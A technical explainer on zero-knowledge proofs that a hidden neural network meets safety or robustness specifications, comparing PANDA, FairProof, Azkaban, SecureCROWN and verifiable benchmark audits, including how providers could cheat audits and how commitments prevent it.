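Anyone can check that x lies in X. For the small network, the claim would be that six hidden weights keep y at or below 2.5 on the whole square and give y = 1.0 at (0.5, 0.25). The safety proof and the proof of inference can be separate, as long as both refer to c.

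A customer can check whether 1.0 is within the limit of 2.5 without cryptography. The proof over the region helps people who need to know in advance, such as a factory about to buy the machine. It also helps with robustness, because one answer doesn't show what the network would have answered if the patient had spelled a symptom differently.

A proof of robustness can also serve as a proof of origin when the output is a label. If the score for "high risk" is higher than every other score throughout a region around x, it is also higher at x itself. The proof therefore shows that the committed network labels this patient "high risk". A numerical output, such as a speed, still needs a separate proof of inference.

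### A witness for "every input"

Practical zero-knowledge systems prove statements of the form "there is a witness that passes this check". For inference, the witness consists of the weights and the values from one run. "The network meets the specification on every input in X" does not have this form, and the prover cannot check the inputs one by one because X contains infinitely many. The prover can instead show that there is a certificate, which is a record that passes checks sufficient to imply that the network meets the specification on all of X.

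CROWN's record is short enough to use for this purpose. For the small network, it consists mainly of the coefficients (1, 1), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0), the constants 0, 2 and 2, the lines for the two ReLUs and the final bound of 3. For larger networks, the record grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

This record proves that y never exceeds 3, which is not enough to prove a limit of 2.5. The owner could prove the 2.5 limit separately for each quarter of the square, under the same commitment, since CROWN's bound is at most 2.5 on every quarter. Four records are enough here, but a full record of case splits can be exponentially long. Although the finished cryptographic proof can be much shorter than the record, the prover still has to work through the whole record, which takes exponential time if the record is exponentially long.

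FairProof (2024) ran into this problem. It proves in zero knowledge that a decision is fair to an individual, meaning that changing a sensitive characteristic such as race or gender would not change the decision. It does this by going through the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. Zhong and colleagues compared it with their own system, PANDA, which uses CROWN's record. On a network with hidden layers of eight and two neurons, FairProof took 66 seconds to produce a proof and PANDA took 35. FairProof's proof was much smaller (19 kB against 4 MB) and quicker to check.

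They then tried FairProof on a small network for handwritten digits, with 20 neurons per hidden layer. The preparation alone took 32 minutes. Of five proofs, four were unfinished after an hour and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 GiB. PANDA took 23 seconds per proof on the same network. (FairProof's developers never released the code for the preparation, so Zhong and colleagues had to rewrite it.)

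### How PANDA builds a proof

PANDA proves local robustness, or any other linear limit on the outputs, for a box-shaped region around an input x0.

1. *Agree on the claim.* The owner and the checker settle x0, the distance ε, the limits on the outputs and the network's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers. All of this is public.
2. *Run CROWN.* The owner runs an integer version of CROWN outside the proof and keeps the full record. This contains every set of coefficients and constants from the backward passes, the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and the lines chosen for it.
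3. *Commit.* The owner commits to the weights and to every number in the record, and so cannot adjust them later to suit the checker's random questions.
4. *Prove the matrix steps.* Using sum-check, the owner shows that each set of coefficients follows from the one before. CROWN treats positive and negative coefficients differently. A lookup table for ReLU handles this, because the positive part of A is ReLU(A) and the negative part is −ReLU(−A).
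5. *Prove the lines.* For every neuron, the owner shows that the two lines enclose the activation function between the neuron's lowest and highest values.
6. *Prove the final bound.* The owner shows that the last upper bound does not exceed the agreed limit, without revealing the bound.

The checker works out from the architecture which proofs should arrive, and rejects the whole set if any is missing or appears twice.

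The proof covers only the finished record, not the search that produced it. Leaving out the search saves a lot of work for functions such as tanh, where CROWN finds its lines by repeated approximation. It is also safe, because a badly chosen but valid line only loosens the bound. This may stop the owner from proving a true claim, but it cannot let them prove a false one.

### Checking a line at four points

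A line has to stay on the correct side of the activation function at all of the infinitely many points in a neuron's range. For ReLU, checking two points is enough for the upper line, which has to meet the ReLU at the neuron's lowest and highest values. Since a ReLU never bends downwards, a line through two of its points cannot fall below it between those points. The lower line has to pass through zero with slope 0 or 1.

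Tanh bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, so checking a bounding line only at the ends of the input range is not enough. Between −2 and 2, the line 0.482·z meets tanh at both ends, but at z = 0.907 the line is at 0.437 and tanh is at 0.720. An owner who got this line accepted as an upper bound on tanh could "prove" bounds that are too low.

The gap between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where their slopes are equal. Tanh has any given slope at no more than two points, z1 to the left of zero and z2 to the right. Checking z1, z2 and both ends is therefore enough to cover the whole range. The line 0.482·z fails this test because its z2 is 0.907.

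However, z2 can lie outside the neuron's range, where it doesn't matter if the line is too low. An owner who had to declare whether this was so would reveal something about the range, and therefore about the weights. PANDA avoids the declaration with a single condition, where u is the neuron's highest value:

(u − z2) · (line at z2 − tanh at z2) ≥ 0.

If z2 lies inside the range, the first factor is positive and the line has to be at or above tanh. For the range from −2 to 0.5, the line joining the two ends of the curve is a valid upper line, although it is 0.031 below tanh at z2 = 0.785, which is outside the range. Both factors are negative there, so their product is positive and the line passes. At z1, PANDA requires the upper line to be at or above tanh. The conditions for lower lines mirror these. Zhong and colleagues prove that CROWN's lines always pass, so the owner loses no certificates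 by hiding the case.

### What PANDA has proved

The table gives average times on one processor core for networks that classify handwritten digits. The largest have 2.9 million weights. The last column shows how long CROWN takes when nothing has to stay secret.

| Layers and width | Activation | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons | ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.0001 s |
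| 3 layers, 1,024 neurons | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.22 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons | Sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 0.47 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 neurons | Tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

Even checking a proof takes at least 20 times as long as running CROWN. If the weights were public, a customer would do better to run CROWN directly, so PANDA is worth using only when the weights must stay secret.

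The tested code does not yet keep them secret because it uses versions of the cryptographic components without the zero-knowledge property. Zhong and colleagues warn against using the code to protect a confidential model, and estimate that the zero-knowledge versions would multiply the proving time by a small constant.

PANDA also cannot prove more than CROWN can. It confirmed every property that CROWN had certified, but on two sentence classifiers from VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark, CROWN certified only 54 of 100 properties for one and 3 of 100 for the other. Some of the remaining properties are presumably false. Others may be true but need case splitting, which lets α,β-CROWN settle almost all of that benchmark.

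The architecture is public as well. A company may regard it as a trade secret, and Zhong and colleagues suggest adding dummy layers to disguise it. Cryptographers are working on more secure ways to hide it. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed proofs of inference that conceal the layout of image networks. *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol meant to scale to a billion weights.

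The most serious limitation is that PANDA rounds down when it rescales a number. If an exact upper bound were 2.503 and PANDA kept two decimal places, it would record 2.50, and the checker would accept that bound even though the calculation only supports 2.503. PANDA's bounds differed from CROWN's by up to 6.3% on the digit networks, and nobody has proved a limit on this difference. A PANDA proof is cryptographically sound, because the owner cannot fake the integer calculation, but the bounds it certifies have not been shown to hold, even for the integer version of the network.

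### Azkaban and SecureCROWN

In *Azkaban*, Baluta and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier zero-knowledge protocols for certifying networks overlooked this rounding problem. Their system uses interval arithmetic that stays valid under rounding, so it would record 2.51 in the example above. It handles fully connected networks and convolutional networks, the usual design for images. It produces proofs up to a hundred times faster than the previous best protocol for individual fairness. According to Zhong and colleagues, PANDA is faster still and its proofs are much smaller. But unlike PANDA's proofs, Azkaban's account for rounding, which seems well worth the extra time for a safety claim. Zhong and colleagues suggest adapting Azkaban's method for PANDA.

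Neither system is designed for a customer whose own data is sensitive. In the hospital example, PANDA would require the patient's symptoms to be public. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which lets a model owner and a data owner run CROWN together without showing each other the weights or the input.

They split each secret number into two random-looking shares that add up to it. A weight of 1 might become 58 and −57, one for each party. Each party can add shares without help, but multiplication takes preparation. Suppose the hidden numbers are 3 and 5. A trusted dealer has already given the parties shares of two random numbers, say 2 and 4, and of their product, 8. The parties reveal only the differences, 3 − 2 = 1 and 5 − 4 = 1. The product is 8 + 1·2 + 1·4 + 1·1 = 15, and the parties can calculate it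 in shares, so neither sees the 3, the 5 or the 15.

At the end, the data owner learns a lower bound on how far one label's score exceeds another's. If the bound is positive, the first label scores higher than the second everywhere in the region. In Song and colleagues' tests, the system took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, and its results matched those of ordinary verification. It supports fully connected ReLU networks with a public architecture.

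SecureCROWN assumes that both parties follow the protocol, though they may try to learn each other's secrets. A proof of origin has to work even when the provider doesn't follow the rules. SecureCROWN doesn't stop the hospital from entering the weights of a more robust network than the one it uses on patients. The result also convinces only the data owner, because the exchange leaves no proof that a regulator could check later. To support the joint claim, the hospital would also have to prove that the shares match a published commitment and that every step followed the protocol.

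### Proving a benchmark score

A provider can partly join a proof of safety to a proof of origin without any certificate, by proving how a hidden model performed on a list of test inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built a system for this, described in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The provider runs the model on each test input and produces a proof of inference, and every proof contains the same hash of the weights. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to produce a proof of that answer with the same hash.

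The provider can publish all the outputs with their proofs, or a single proof of the final score. Publishing the outputs lets outsiders calculate other measures, such as a face-recognition model's error rate for each group of people, but it also lets competitors use the outputs to train a copy of the model. A proof of the score alone prevents this copying, but it also hides any difference in error rates between groups.

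In 2024, the time and storage that proofs required ruled this out for all but tiny language models. Proving one inference by a model with 250,000 weights took 46 minutes and needed a 219 GB key. At that speed, proving the answers to 1,000 questions would take 32 days, even if each answer were one token long. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion weights. At that rate, proving 1,000 one-token answers, each with a window of 1,024 tokens, would take roughly two and a half hours.

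A score covers only the inputs on the list. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, a thesis from Emory University, extends the idea to robustness. Instead of verifying the region exactly, it samples using verifiable randomness and proves the network's forward runs. On small artificial networks, this distinguished fair models from unfair ones. Sampling can miss a rare violation that an attacker would look for.

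### Committing before the test

Luck and colleagues found that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can certify over 99% accuracy on it with a model that scores below 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. They reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to this kind of cheating.

Their remedy depends mostly on the order of the steps. The provider commits to the model before the auditor draws the test data, which must be independent of both the model and its training data. The provider then proves the model's score on that data, and customers later receive proofs of inference that refer to the same commitment. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes this audit has the certified property on the underlying distribution, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate.

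The weights are fixed before the test inputs are drawn, so the inputs are a random sample and the formulas for statistical guarantees apply. A run of 1,000 prompts with no failures then gives an upper limit of 0.53% on the failure rate. The same result would mean very little if the provider had seen the prompts before fixing the weights, because it could have trained the model to behave well on just those prompts.

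The auditor also cannot reuse test data once the provider has learned much of it, so regular audits need a steady supply of new data. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe model will pass. A model that violates the specification 0.53% of the time has a 0.5% chance of producing no violations on 1,000 prompts. A provider who submitted 200 such models, each tested on fresh prompts, would have a 63% chance that at least one would pass. The auditor therefore has to count the attempts and require stronger evidence as the number grows.

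Proofs made for each customer's query avoid the problem of known audit data, because the provider has no fixed test set to prepare for. Luck and colleagues rate FairProof as resistant for this reason. PANDA could work the same way, with a new certificate around each patient's symptoms.

For large language models, current systems could come closest to the joint claim by auditing a committed model and then producing proofs of inference. This would tie the failure rate measured in the audit to the model that answers customers, but it would not cover prompts that an attacker invents after the audit.

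### Requirements for a language model

FlashProve works on a model over 100,000 times as large as the largest network in PANDA's tests. To extend the safety proof to language models, a system would need at least the following.

- *A short certificate for transformers.* PANDA's four-point check works for functions of a single number, so attention and softmax need new checks, as well as bounds tight enough to prove something. Cryptography cannot help with that, because it can only hide a certificate that already exists.
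- *A region that covers the whole reply.* Each token that the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. The region therefore has to contain every text the model might write along the way, or the provider has to certify a new region at each token. The property also has to hold whichever of the permitted tokens the random sampling picks.
- *Bounds that cover the arithmetic in use.* The safety certificate has to hold for the integer version of the model that the proof of inference covers, including its rounding, which calls for something like Azkaban's interval arithmetic.
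- *One commitment for both proofs.* PANDA commits to the weights with an elliptic curve, while *Sable* uses a tree of hashes. A provider who combined two such systems would have to prove that both commitments contain the same weights, rounded in the same way. Elliptic-curve commitments would also be exposed to a large quantum computer.
- *No missing checks.* A certificate adds many conditions to the proof, and developers will want to remove redundant ones to save time. Xue and colleagues show why this is risky. Suppose x + y = 10, and the system checks that x and y both lie between 0 and 10. Either range check follows from the other one and the equation, so removing one is harmless. Removing both would let a cheating prover use x = −5 and y = 15.
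- *An affordable running time.* PANDA's cost grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons, the same as CROWN's. The n³ comes from multiplying n-by-n matrices.

By this formula, doubling the depth multiplies the work by four, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. But in PANDA's tests, widening a three-layer ReLU network from 20 to 1,024 neurons raised the proving time only from 43 to 102 seconds, because most of that time went to lookups rather than matrix products. The n³ term will dominate once networks are wide enough.

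Transformers are very wide in this sense, because attention connects the tokens and a tool has to track the numbers for all of them together. GPT-2 has 768 numbers per token in each layer, so a ten-token text has 7,680 and a full prompt of 1,024 tokens has 786,432. If the computation grew with the cube of the width, the full prompt would take about a million times as much to certify as the short text.

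How often the provider has to do this computation depends on the property. A proof over one fixed region would serve every customer until the weights changed, so a developer could reasonably run a computation for months to produce it. Local robustness, however, needs a new proof for every input.
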